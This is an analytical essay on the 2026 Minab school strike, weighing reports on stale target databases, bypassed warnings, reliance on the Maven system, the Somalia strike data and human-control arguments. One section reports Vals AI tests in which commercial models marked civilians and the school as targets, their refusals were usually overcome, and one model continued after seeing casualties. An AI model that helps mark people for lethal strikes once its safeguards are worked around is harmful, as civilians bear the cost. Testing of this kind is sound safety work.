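In Albergotti's article a week later, former military officials and people who knew about parts of the bombing campaign blamed those who gather intelligence and study satellite pictures to build target lists. They said analysts had missed changes in the pictures, and others had missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti added that AI would probably not have made this error, because even an internet search could have found the school.

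Good evidence supports the claim that people were responsible for the wrong entry. This does not show that AI would have avoided the error, since CENTCOM was not using a program that searches the internet for schools. The headline's contrast between humans and AI also leaves out the possibility that people made the mistake and software passed it along.

### The analyst's note and the bypassed warnings

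In June, Bloomberg reported that an analyst had seen changes at the Minab site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff had reviewed the building several times, but nobody had updated its entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the report from the Los Angeles Times.

The official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering data by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, and in the mid-2010s some of the target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, so Minab was an instance of a known problem.

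The Decoder also relays a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the football pitch and painted walls were already there, so its age alone would not explain the mistake. The imagery may have been too blurred, or nobody may have studied that corner of it. A reviewer may also have seen the pitch and not found it unusual, since military bases have sports grounds too.

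According to Common Dreams, three sources told CNN for a 7 July report that senior officers had received warnings that the intelligence behind the targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. The New Arab reports in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

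Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a Chinese state agency's summary of the CNN report, adds that both MIDB and MARS showed that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. It says Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for targets in the last stage before the war and for weeks after it began. Short of time, staff first updated the entries on missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that seemed most dangerous to US forces. Many lower-level entries, including the school's, were still out of date when the war began.

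None of these retellings makes clear how CNN's sources knew this. If they were right, the computers had correctly flagged the need for a check and people went ahead anyway, which would be the opposite of automation bias. It would also be harder to call the strike an unforeseeable accident.

By then the inquiry had slowed. Egypt Independent's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), a reprint of another CNN report, describes the military's usual three-stage assessment of a strike. The military completed the first two stages within a week of the attack, and they indicated US responsibility. In the third, analysts, usually at the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant satellite imagery and other intelligence. Three sources said nobody had ordered that stage by early July. CENTCOM had also restricted the interviews with service members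 involved in the strike to a handful of officers.

A US official gave CNN a more favourable explanation, saying that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the incident needed a review by someone outside CENTCOM and the agencies involved. The investigator submitted findings to CENTCOM in April, and the official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That could plausibly explain a long investigation, but one of CNN's sources said that both reviews could have run at the same time, and the command under investigation was left with the findings.

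### What Bloomberg reported in September

On 18 September Bloomberg published a longer investigation that cited officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. These officials were closer to the evidence than most of the people who had spoken in March, and had several more months of work to draw on. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) gives a detailed account of what they said.

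The officials described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and overreliance on Maven. Outdated records listed the Minab site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some people at CENTCOM relied too heavily on the software. Some users expected it to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why.

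This is the most specific evidence that AI software handled the school's entry. The entry already described the site as military when it went in, so this doesn't show that the software made that decision. The word "recommended" also gives little detail about how Maven treated the entry. The program may have compared the site with others and ranked it highly, or it may have passed nearly everything it received.

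Palantir denied responsibility. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it was not the company's job to keep the data correct or to find flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was to blame. Two people who knew Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. After the strike, however, Palantir added functions that review the underlying intelligence again and flag inconsistencies people may have missed. According to Torpey, they have reportedly caught some anomalies already. The additions suggest that in February Maven had no such check, or a weaker one, and that users could not count on it to catch old records, though they are not an admission of fault.

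Officials in March thought new technology was an unlikely cause, while officials in September named it as a contributing one. The accounts may differ because the two groups were answering different questions. Old data explains how a school came to have a military label, and reliance on Maven helps explain why nobody removed the label before the attack. Investigators may also have changed their minds after interviewing the staff.

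Everyone involved also had a reason to shift blame. CENTCOM looks better if the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied bad data, the agency looks better if CENTCOM failed to check it, and Palantir looks better if its customer was at fault. An officer who approved the target might find it easier to admit trusting a computer too much than ignoring a warning. The officials in Bloomberg's report could have had similar motives, but their account is more credible because they listed the software as one failure among several.

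Some retellings were less careful. Wilkins (2026), in *It Turns Out the US Military Really Did Use AI*, wrote that an AI system played a pivotal role in an American war crime, though the officials had called overreliance one of several failures. Wilkins also wrote that the system had not yet been identified, although Bloomberg had named it as Maven.

No official US finding has settled the matter since. Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), and in September officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that same month that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, but this does not establish what Maven did. On 23 October David Petraeus, a retired general who once ran CENTCOM,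 said he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). He is probably right, but "believes" suggests that he was judging from experience.

### Three ways the building could have become a target

In the simplest account, software hardly mattered, because analysts recorded the building as part of a naval base while it still was, nobody corrected the entry, and officers used it to plan a strike. The blog essay *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* imagines how this could have happened. The compound would have had a number in MIDB and a set of aiming points, one of them on the building that later became the school. Planners would have put these into the naval part of a contingency plan for war with Iran, and the plan would have gone unused until somebody needed it.

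The essay is openly speculative, but it explains well why missiles struck a dozen other structures in the compound, including the clinic, in one morning. It also fits a former senior defence official's account in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. The official says specialists designate targets years in advance, with several layers of oversight, but a building already in the database may not get another review until somebody considers striking it.

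The United States had made a similar mistake long before Maven existed. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. Kevin Baker retells the story in *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay on the Minab strike. CIA analysts wanted to hit a Yugoslav arms agency and had its street address but no coordinates. They estimated its location from three outdated maps and chose a building 440 metres from the agency, which the embassy had recently moved into. The State Department knew about the move, but the military's database of facilities did not include it. Several reviews missed the error because each relied on the one before. On the night of the strike, an intelligence analyst telephoned headquarters with doubts, but he couldn't say exactly what was wrong, and the attack went ahead.

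The State Department, like the analyst who recorded changes at Minab in 2019, had the right information, but the people choosing targets did not see it. The Belgrade bombing shows that an outdated record and a chain of reviewers who trust it are enough to destroy the wrong building, but it doesn't rule out other causes in Minab.

In a second account, Maven took in the same outdated entry and recommended the site for the first day, and people trusted the result. The main evidence is Bloomberg's September investigation. The claim that Maven processed and recommended the site comes from people involved in the review and is about this particular target. It is less certain that people trusted the result. The officials said that some users expected Maven to catch old records, but not whether those users reviewed Minab.

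CNN's account also fits poorly with the idea of misplaced trust, because commanders who bypassed a warning about old data knew they were taking a risk. Both accounts could still be true if they describe different people. A senior officer might have waived the update to save time, while a planner further down the chain of command assumed that Maven would reject any outdated record. It would help to know whether the warnings in the databases were still visible once an entry had been loaded into Maven, but none of the accounts covers this.

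In the third history, software classified the building as military by itself, using pictures or other data. This is probably what many people imagine when they hear about an AI target list. Maven has tools that could have contributed to such a classification. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists computer-vision object detection among Maven's basic capabilities, and in public demonstrations a user can select a target that AI has detected.

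A few details in the Post's account would fit this history, but none confirms it. One source said the building was listed as a factory, an odd label for part of a naval base. Perhaps a program had misread a large flat roof, but a person could also have chosen the label. Another source remembered confusion about why the building was on the list at all, which may simply have been the shock of officials who had just learned that they had hit a school. Staff had also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, but the source who mentioned them did not know whether the school was among them.

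The evidence against this history is much stronger. The Defense Intelligence Agency's coding marked the building as military, and the analyst who noticed changes in 2019 was looking at a site that the United States had already classified as a naval facility. According to Baker, the Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017, after the new walls had separated the school from the base, so a military classification that dates from when the building was part of the base must be older than Maven. Albergotti also reports that the military's AI was mostly designed to help with unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound was a fixed and familiar one.

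The second history is the most likely, as long as it allows for haste and deliberate shortcuts as well as misplaced trust. The simple history gets the original mistake right but doesn't account for what officials told Bloomberg about Maven. Preferring it means assuming that people involved in the review misunderstood or misdescribed the software's role. Software could have classified the building only if several seemingly independent accounts of an old human entry are all wrong.

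### Baker's argument about Claude and Maven

In an essay published in March and revised for The Guardian, Baker attacks the way people discussed the strike. Within days, he writes, coverage centred on whether Claude had selected the school. People asked whether the model had hallucinated, whether it was aligned with human values and whether Anthropic was partly to blame. Baker thinks almost none of this was relevant to the event, because the targeting ran on Maven, and the parts of Maven that matter are older than language models. Computer vision finds objects in satellite pictures, and other software combines the results with radar and drone footage. Palantir added language models only in late 2024, to summarise documents and answer questions.

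Baker borrows an explanation from the scholar Morgan Ames, who studied "charismatic" technologies that draw attention and credit away from everything around them. Critics are as susceptible as enthusiasts. People who accuse Claude of killing children and people who defend it are all talking about Claude instead of asking who kept the database or who decided that checking took too long. He writes that calling the strike an AI problem "gives those decisions, and those people, a place to hide".

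Baker's larger argument is that Maven cut out slow parts of the targeting process, such as meetings and arguments over a file, where somebody might have noticed that a case didn't fit its category. The military counted the time and people saved as a gain. Operators used to work across eight or nine separate systems and move information between them by hand. Maven put everything on one screen, where targets move through columns like tasks on an office planning board, and three clicks turn a point on a map into a formal detection. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, about 2,000 people handled targeting for the whole theatre. In later Army exercises, 20 soldiers with Maven handled the same volume.

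His best evidence is a study by John Fyfe, a US Air Force officer, of the air operations centre during the 2003 invasion. British officers led some of the shifts and worked more cautiously than their American colleagues, under tighter rules. Fyfe found no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage on the British-led shifts. Those shifts may have dealt with different targets, so the comparison doesn't prove that working more slowly saved lives, but it makes it reasonable to suspect that some of the delay was useful.

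Others shared Baker's concern about where the blame was going. The Philadelphia Inquirer's 8 March column *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (2026) argued that the debate about AI was obscuring the responsibility of Americans. In April, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof held the Pentagon responsible in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). She compared Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and 10 civilians in 2021.

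Later reporting has mostly supported Baker's view of Claude's role. No named or anonymous official has said that Claude chose the school, and the failures Bloomberg described in September involved Maven and the data that went into it. Some writers still gave Claude a larger role. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, wrote that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which is hard to reconcile with officials telling The New York Times that it does not directly create targets. But Baker may go slightly too far when he rules out any role for language models in finding targets, because the same officials said Claude helped to identify points of interest. Claude could have repeated the old description if it summarised the Minab file for somebody, but there is no evidence that it did.

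He also exaggerates elsewhere. He writes that "Nobody was arguing about Maven", but more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site. He explains why nobody looked the school up online by citing a pace of a thousand targeting decisions an hour, but that was a goal for the Army's exercises in 2024. Strikes on the first day in Iran averaged roughly 42 an hour.

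At the exercise pace, each of 20 people would have 72 seconds per decision. At the pace of the first day in Iran, the same 20 people, working without a break, could spend almost half an hour on each target, and CENTCOM had many more analysts than that. Staff were clearly under pressure, but somebody could have found a few minutes to search for one building. Not doing so was a matter of priorities, which is close to what Baker argues in the rest of the essay.

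Baker's argument is awkward for campaigners who want to make Minab a story about AI, but he doesn't clear the software of blame. He treats Maven as part of the institution, a tool officials chose so that they could work faster with fewer people. On that view, it makes little sense to ask whether a human or a machine was to blame, because people built the machine into their procedure and it changed how they behaved.

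### How much of Asaro's claim survives

Asaro reportedly said that AI produced the target list, that nobody supervised it and that it led to the deaths. Whether AI produced the list depends on which one he meant. Analysts had the Minab site on the standing target list for years, and the available evidence indicates that people put it there. Maven recommended targets for a separate list of places to attack on the first day, apparently including this site, and people approved them. "AI target list" is a defensible shorthand for that second list, but some readers may wrongly take it to mean that a computer found the school and called it a base.

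The Arms Control Association said the school was on an AI-generated list, and attributed this to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment. Its statement has the same ambiguity. It also has less support than it seems to, because the officials who described that assessment to The New York Times thought new technology was probably not to blame.

"Unsupervised" could mean at least three things: that the target went from the software to the ship without anyone examining it, that reviewers looked too quickly, or that they had enough time and still missed the mistake. The accounts include some evidence of each, depending on the check.

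| Check | What happened with the Minab building | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the database entry | Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry | The Decoder |
| Warnings that the data was old | Senior commanders bypassed them | Common Dreams |
| Vetting by the intelligence agencies | Unclear whether CENTCOM asked for it | The Decoder |
| Civilian-harm team | No member reviewed the site before the strike | Torpey |
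| Last look in the final 24 to 48 hours | Normal practice, but unconfirmed here | Albergotti |
| Approval | One source called it an approved target, but the approver is unknown | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

The literal claim that nobody reviewed the target is almost certainly false. People had examined the building over the years, and at least one source said it was an approved target. There is good evidence that the review before the war was hurried. Commanders wanted lists quickly, and Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for additional confirmations. But haste can't explain why the earlier reviews failed, because there was plenty of time between 2019 and 2026 to connect one analyst's remarks to the right database.

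"No review" is accurate for the check that civilian-harm teams do. Michigan Public (2026) explains that these teams help commanders draw up no-strike lists that include schools, and make sure that targets are military. The Pentagon had cut the teams by about 90 per cent, and CENTCOM's went from ten people to one. Nobody from any of them looked at Minab. A team of ten could not have examined a thousand targets closely either, but its job included checking whether a walled-off building with a painted playground was a school.

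The biggest gap in what the public knows is whether CENTCOM asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target list, which was optional. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step before the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could hardly find people for the work as early as 2017. Either CENTCOM asked for vetting and the agencies missed the error, or somebody decided that a list of this size didn't need it.

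Asaro's word is also, in one sense, fairer than it first appears, because supervising a program includes knowing what it can't do. Some of the people using Maven evidently thought it would warn them about old records, and nobody seems to have corrected them before the war. They were reviewing targets without properly understanding the tool that had recommended them, so the program could fairly be called "poorly supervised."

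His third claim, that the list led to the deaths, is true in that missiles hit the school because it was listed as a military target. It is much harder to say whether the AI made a difference. The Guards' navy was a top target of the campaign, and the compound had been in the files for years, so planners working without Maven could easily have chosen it for the first day from the same wrong entry. The former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, while people could not keep up. They were describing the campaign in general, but their view fits this strike.

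Xinhua's summary puts the school among the lower-level targets that staff did not get round to updating. The same site then came out of Maven as a recommendation for day one. A target can be a low priority for updating and a high priority for attack, since a fixed compound can wait for a check in a way that a mobile missile launcher can't. Still, if planners would otherwise have left the compound for later in the week, the recommendation could have led to deaths that a later strike might have avoided, because schools across Iran were closing that morning. None of the accounts gives the compound's place in CENTCOM's plans before staff loaded it into Maven.

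## What tests and strike records show about AI-assisted targeting

The officials' accounts of Minab concern one building, so they can't show how often software and the people using it make this kind of mistake. Some evidence on that appeared in the week of the Geneva conference. On 17 November 2026 the AI evaluation company Vals AI published tests in which commercial models marked targets in pictures, including some of Minab. A day later Airwars published a study of civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there. Other researchers have run experiments on how people treat a machine's advice about killing.

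### AI models and the pictures of Minab

In *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (Vals AI, 2026), Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested 14 models from eight developers in three exercises, mainly to see whether the models would refuse to do part of the work of an autonomous weapon.

For the first, they built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches and armoured vehicles as well as civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They saved images from almost 200 camera positions, showing the scene as attack, bomber and observer drones would see it, and told models to mark the military targets. Models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated.

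*You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in the plain version of this exercise, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target 71 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 36 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 6 per cent. These are not error rates, because a model that marked only a tank would also count, and a low rate may only mean that the model declined the task.

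In the second exercise, models examined pictures from an observer drone and reported whether they saw people. A simulated strike followed each positive report, and the model then received a picture of the result. In one version, the model also chose where the drone went next. Most models continued after seeing casualties. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, wrote in its reasoning that one picture looked like a scene with casualties and added "that's fine, just report".

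The third exercise used real satellite pictures of the part of Minab where the school stands beside the naval compound. Models marked targets and ranked them by priority. According to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026), the pictures dated from 2024 and 2025, and Vals's charts show 32 trials for each condition. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of the 32 plain trials (69 per cent). Three OpenAI models never marked it in those trials.

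The three models that never marked the school in the plain trials marked it in 28 to 41 per cent of trials in another condition. They probably scored zero because they held back from the task, not because they recognised a school. Refusals were uncommon across all the exercises, and Vals AI could usually overcome them. No separate filter blocked any request.

Thirty-two trials on one place measure how consistently a model treats that place, but not how often it would mistake a school for a military building elsewhere. Vals picked a site where people had already made that error, and a model might do much better with a school in a residential street. To judge whether 69 per cent is bad by human standards, we would also need to know how analysts interpret the same pictures without an accompanying file.

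Jaff and Ozerov acknowledge that Vals AI did not measure how accurately models pick targets, whether the results would satisfy the law of war, or how the models would perform within the US military's own procedures. Vals also did not ask the models to decide on strikes. Jaff and Ozerov thought general-purpose models were too slow for live use on drones, and worried more that someone would use them to label battlefield footage for training dedicated targeting systems. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal adds that Vals tested commercial models, not the versions companies supply to militaries.

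Anthropic replied that the examples broke its rules and that it was already working on further safeguards. OpenAI said it was updating its models' behaviour around drones. Both companies were responding to a finding about misuse by customers. With a military that has a contract and a lawful purpose, the worry is instead that the model will assist as asked but misidentify the building.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey object more broadly to testing models in isolation. In *Testing the Limits*, they argue that a model that does acceptably on a fixed benchmark may behave very differently when people must process thousands of outputs in seconds. They want tests of the whole system, including the data, screens, operators and pace. By their reasoning, the Vals result could matter less or more in practice. An officer with a good map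 might delete the box around the school at a glance, while an officer with an old file saying "naval facility" might take the box as confirmation.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The Airwars study examines real strikes and deaths, which the model tests cannot. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, draws on journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which dates Maven's arrival in Somalia to December 2017. US special forces had a base at Baledogle airfield in the country. The software was an early form of computer vision that searched drone video for people and vehicles.

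Airwars compared the two years before that month with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts in the first three rows below, and the last row is calculated from them.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
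| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because US forces carried out far more strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

The higher toll per strike is also the less certain part of the result. The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven of 64, or about nine, to one in five of 153, or a little over 30. With numbers this small, that rise could easily be due to chance. The growth in the number of strikes is too large to be chance, but governments can order more strikes for many reasons.

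The Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia in March 2017. Bot Mutiny recounts that commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Around the same time, the administration let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more. Each of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the danger of each one, even if software played no role.

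Maven's effect is hard to separate from that of the new rules. The rules took effect about eight months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes months under both the old and new rules. Comparing only the eight months between the two changes with 2018 would be a fairer test of Maven, although it would leave even fewer strikes to count.

The number of civilian deaths is also disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a running tally since 2007, gives 91 to 167 deaths in incidents where it rates the reporting as fair or the US has confirmed the harm, and 244 to 407 in all alleged incidents. The study's two minimums total 104, which is more than 91 even though they cover only four years. The study therefore probably includes some of the weaker allegations, unless Airwars has since upgraded some cases.

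The US military had acknowledged five deaths by the time of that tally. New America, a Washington think tank, counted 6 to 31 civilian deaths in 219 strikes during Trump's first term, according to Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025). That term includes all of the study's second period, for which Airwars counted at least 79. The gap is too wide to be explained by rounding or a few doubtful cases. Airwars gives more weight to local reports, which is reasonable where the US military seldom investigates on the ground, but a rise in local reports could partly reflect growing attention to the strikes.

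Nobody outside the Pentagon knows which of the 153 strikes used Maven. The Intercept's co-published version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), says that other factors contributed and that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible", although its headline suggests that AI caused the rise.

Airwars' more careful conclusion is that it found no evidence of AI reducing harm. That is a fair answer to people who promised it would. Palantir still told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. But Maven could have either reduced or increased harm without the change being visible in the data. If it had prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused many more, the totals would look much the same.

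The study describes one strike in which Maven's role is known, though it happened in Syria. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review.

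If Barakat's account is true, the software worked as designed by detecting a real vehicle. It couldn't tell who was inside, and the commander attacked anyway. Without the detection, the helicopters' crews might never have noticed the three men. His account is better evidence that AI contributed to civilian deaths than the Somali totals are, but it describes a single case.

### How people treat a machine's advice

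Several of the arguments about Minab assume that people defer to software. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), by researchers from Georgetown University, the University of Pennsylvania and the US Military Academy, gives several reasons why officers in particular might. The average officer may not have the training to understand where AI fails. Current AI also tends to produce plausible falsehoods instead of obvious breakdowns, which makes its errors harder to notice. Sometimes military procedures tell operators to act on a recommendation without thinking critically about it, so the deference is not always a psychological slip.

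The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which the same researchers, quoted in Defense One (2026), describe as an inclination to "prematurely distrust automated outputs". Someone with this tendency would reject a correct warning because it came from a computer. A military can have both problems, in different places or at different times.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) reports two experiments that provide strong evidence that people trust AI advice too much. In a simulation, participants identified figures as enemies or civilian allies, and a robot then agreed or disagreed. The robot's advice was random, so participants would have done best to ignore it, but many changed their minds, and accuracy fell by about 20 per cent in both experiments.

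People were less willing to defer to the advice when they had judged someone a civilian than when they had judged someone an enemy. They also reversed themselves more readily when their first answer had been wrong, apparently because they had been less sure of it. The researchers suggest that people may be better at resisting bad advice to harm someone than bad advice to hold fire. That is mildly encouraging, though it also means that bad advice could lead troops to hold fire against a real threat.

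By contrast, the largest test with military participants found strong evidence of algorithm aversion but not of automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare*, Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech, Michael Gross of the University of Haifa and a colleague built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. The aversion was especially strong when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

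The third researcher, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), says participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The researcher also complains that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence, and repeat the claim so much that it could become conventional wisdom. The responses of the 2,000 soldiers are a useful correction to the claim that soldiers simply do what the software tells them.

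However, an experiment has trouble reproducing the pressure that a targeting cell can face. The participants had a case to decide, while Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers in Gaza had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. A person who distrusts software when there is time to think may still approve its proposals under that kind of time pressure.

The Israeli researchers also found that explanations of how the software reached its result made people less averse to it. That would be a success when the software is right, but a clear explanation could also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. An explanation such as "Listed as a naval facility, inside a known compound" would have sounded reasonable but been wrong about the school.

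### The case that AI can protect civilians

Computers ought to catch errors like those at Minab. The Decoder describes the unconnected databases as a gap that AI is supposed to close. A program with access to both the analyst's 2019 note and the official record could well have detected the conflict between them. Ordinary software, without AI, can compare the date of a record with the date of the last picture.

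Software could also free people to look for schools. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) cites the Army's experience that 20 people with Maven can do the work of 2,000. A military that kept even a hundred of the other 1,980 could assign them to that search.

In a hypothetical example, commanders have 1,000 candidate targets, five of which are really civilian buildings. A program that catches nine in ten of the civilian buildings and wrongly flags one in ten of the other targets would flag about 104 places. Only four or five of those warnings would be right, but staff would have 104 files to study closely instead of 1,000. Even a program this mediocre would be worth having as long as somebody read the warnings.

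The best evidence comes from the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. According to a Pentagon report that Shoker and Dorsey discuss, the centre developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven, along with an AI assistant. In an Army exercise, these reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent. A check that used to take an hour and 40 minutes would take three minutes, so commanders could hardly cite a lack of time as a reason for not doing it.

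Shoker and Dorsey write that nobody has independently verified the figure, and that saving time is different from getting the answer right. They ask why the military was not already using such tools if they help. They also point out that the centre went from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025, so the Pentagon was cutting the staff who built the tool while praising what it did. They also make a legal argument. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and when technology makes a precaution feasible, it can raise the standard by which lawyers judge an attack. By boasting of a three-minute check, the Pentagon makes it harder to excuse a strike that went ahead without one.

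There is very little evidence on how AI-assisted targeting affects the number of deaths. Shoker and Dorsey cite a reported average of 300 civilian deaths a day in the 2003 "shock and awe" campaign in Iraq, and Airwars' count of nearly 1,700 in Iran over the first 40 days of the 2026 war, or about 42 a day. The campaigns differed in too many other ways to show how much of the difference was due to the software. In 2003, for example, a ground army was fighting its way to Baghdad. The figures therefore don't reliably support either Shoker and Dorsey, who use them to argue that war has not become more precise, or a defender of AI targeting, who could take them as a sign that it has.

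### How much of this carries over to Minab

The Vals result bears most directly on the account in which software classified the school as military by itself. It makes that account more plausible in general, since a much newer model than any available in February repeatedly marked the building from recent pictures. It doesn't weaken the evidence that people had entered the building in the database years before. The test may be more informative about the proposed remedy. The result of 22 out of 32 should worry a commander who hopes that fresh pictures and a language model would have saved the school. But Vals told models to find targets, and a model that fails at that task could still do well at a safety check, which would ask whether anything in the picture might be a school.

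Somalia is a poor comparison for Minab because the technology and type of target were different. In Somalia, computer vision searched live video for people and vehicles, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site with an old file. The number of strikes may still matter in both cases. Most of the additional deaths in Somalia came with additional strikes, and if Maven let CENTCOM hit more places on the first morning in Iran, more wrong entries would have led to strikes even if the software made no errors of its own. The Somali data can't confirm this because it doesn't separate the effect of Maven from that of the new rules.

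Participants in the Israeli experiments were most cautious when they could see that a strike would harm many civilians. A file that described the school as part of a naval base would have given CENTCOM reviewers no reason to expect children there, so they would not have seen the risk that made the Israelis hesitate. The experiments are therefore weak evidence against the reports that some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on Maven. The label had also come from human analysts, whom the participants trusted more than the software, so a reviewer could have been sceptical of Maven and still believed the Defense Intelligence Agency.

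The robot experiments suggest that warnings might help, since participants gave up the belief that someone was an enemy fairly easily when a machine's assessment contradicted it. At Minab, by most accounts, Maven's recommendation did not contradict the record, so the planners who saw it may have had no reason to look again. The databases carried warnings that their information was old, and if CNN's sources are right, senior officers saw those warnings and went ahead. The experiments did not test how people respond to warnings when a general is waiting for the target list.

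## Whether meaningful human control would have prevented the strike

The campaigners' remedy rests on an argument Peter Asaro made about fourteen years before the Minab strike. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he held that nobody may leave the decision to kill to an automated process, however well it performs. He proposed a treaty based on the single principle that every use of lethal force needs "an informed and considered human decision" about the lives it will take.

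### Why Asaro thinks a person must decide

Asaro treats whether a program should have the authority to kill as a moral question. Experiments can show whether the program distinguishes civilians from combatants as well as a soldier does, but they can't settle whether it should have that authority.

One of his reasons is that the law of war needs interpretation. Civilians who take a direct part in fighting lose their protection while they do so, and the Red Cross has issued guidance on recognising them. Under its guidance, the act must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause it directly, and must aim to help one side. If a farmer drives a truckload of diesel towards a front line, an officer has to work out who the fuel is for, what difference it will make and whether the farmer means to help an army. Asaro argues that chess suits computers because its rules leave nothing to interpret, whereas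 people have to judge how legal rules apply to each new case.

Another reason comes from due process. In court, an accused person can ask a judge whether a rule fits the circumstances. Asaro thinks this human consideration is part of justice, so an automated court would be unjust even if it made fewer mistakes. He applies the same reasoning to war. A commander may pass authority to a subordinate, who then shares the responsibility, but the commander must keep supervising that person. A machine can't bear responsibility, so a commander can't pass authority to it.

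If a machine made fewer mistakes than people do, insisting on a human decision might lead to more deaths. Asaro replies that the military could use such a machine for advice and still leave the decision to a person. This works well for a fixed target like the Minab compound, because people have time to consider the advice, but less well for a gun that has seconds to shoot down an incoming shell.

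The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Asaro criticises, find the moral objection hard to argue with because people either accept or reject it. Asaro answers that the law already contains the principle, since its rules apply to human beings and require them to deliberate. Kahn (2022) calls this position "Prohibitionism" and sees much in its favour but proposes an alternative. But such rules don't settle how often people must decide. A government could claim to obey them by having a person decide once, when launching a weapon that then picks many targets. Asaro's demand for a human decision on each use of force is therefore the easiest part of his position to dispute.

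Much of this has little to do with Minab. Whether children attend lessons in a building is a question of fact and takes far less interpretation than the case of the farmer's diesel. In a shorter, more relevant passage, Asaro says that including a human is "a necessary, but not a sufficient requirement". The person also needs enough time, suitable training and good information, and must answer for the result. He thinks a poorly trained person who presses a button to approve each target in a list streamed to a screen may be no better than an automaton.

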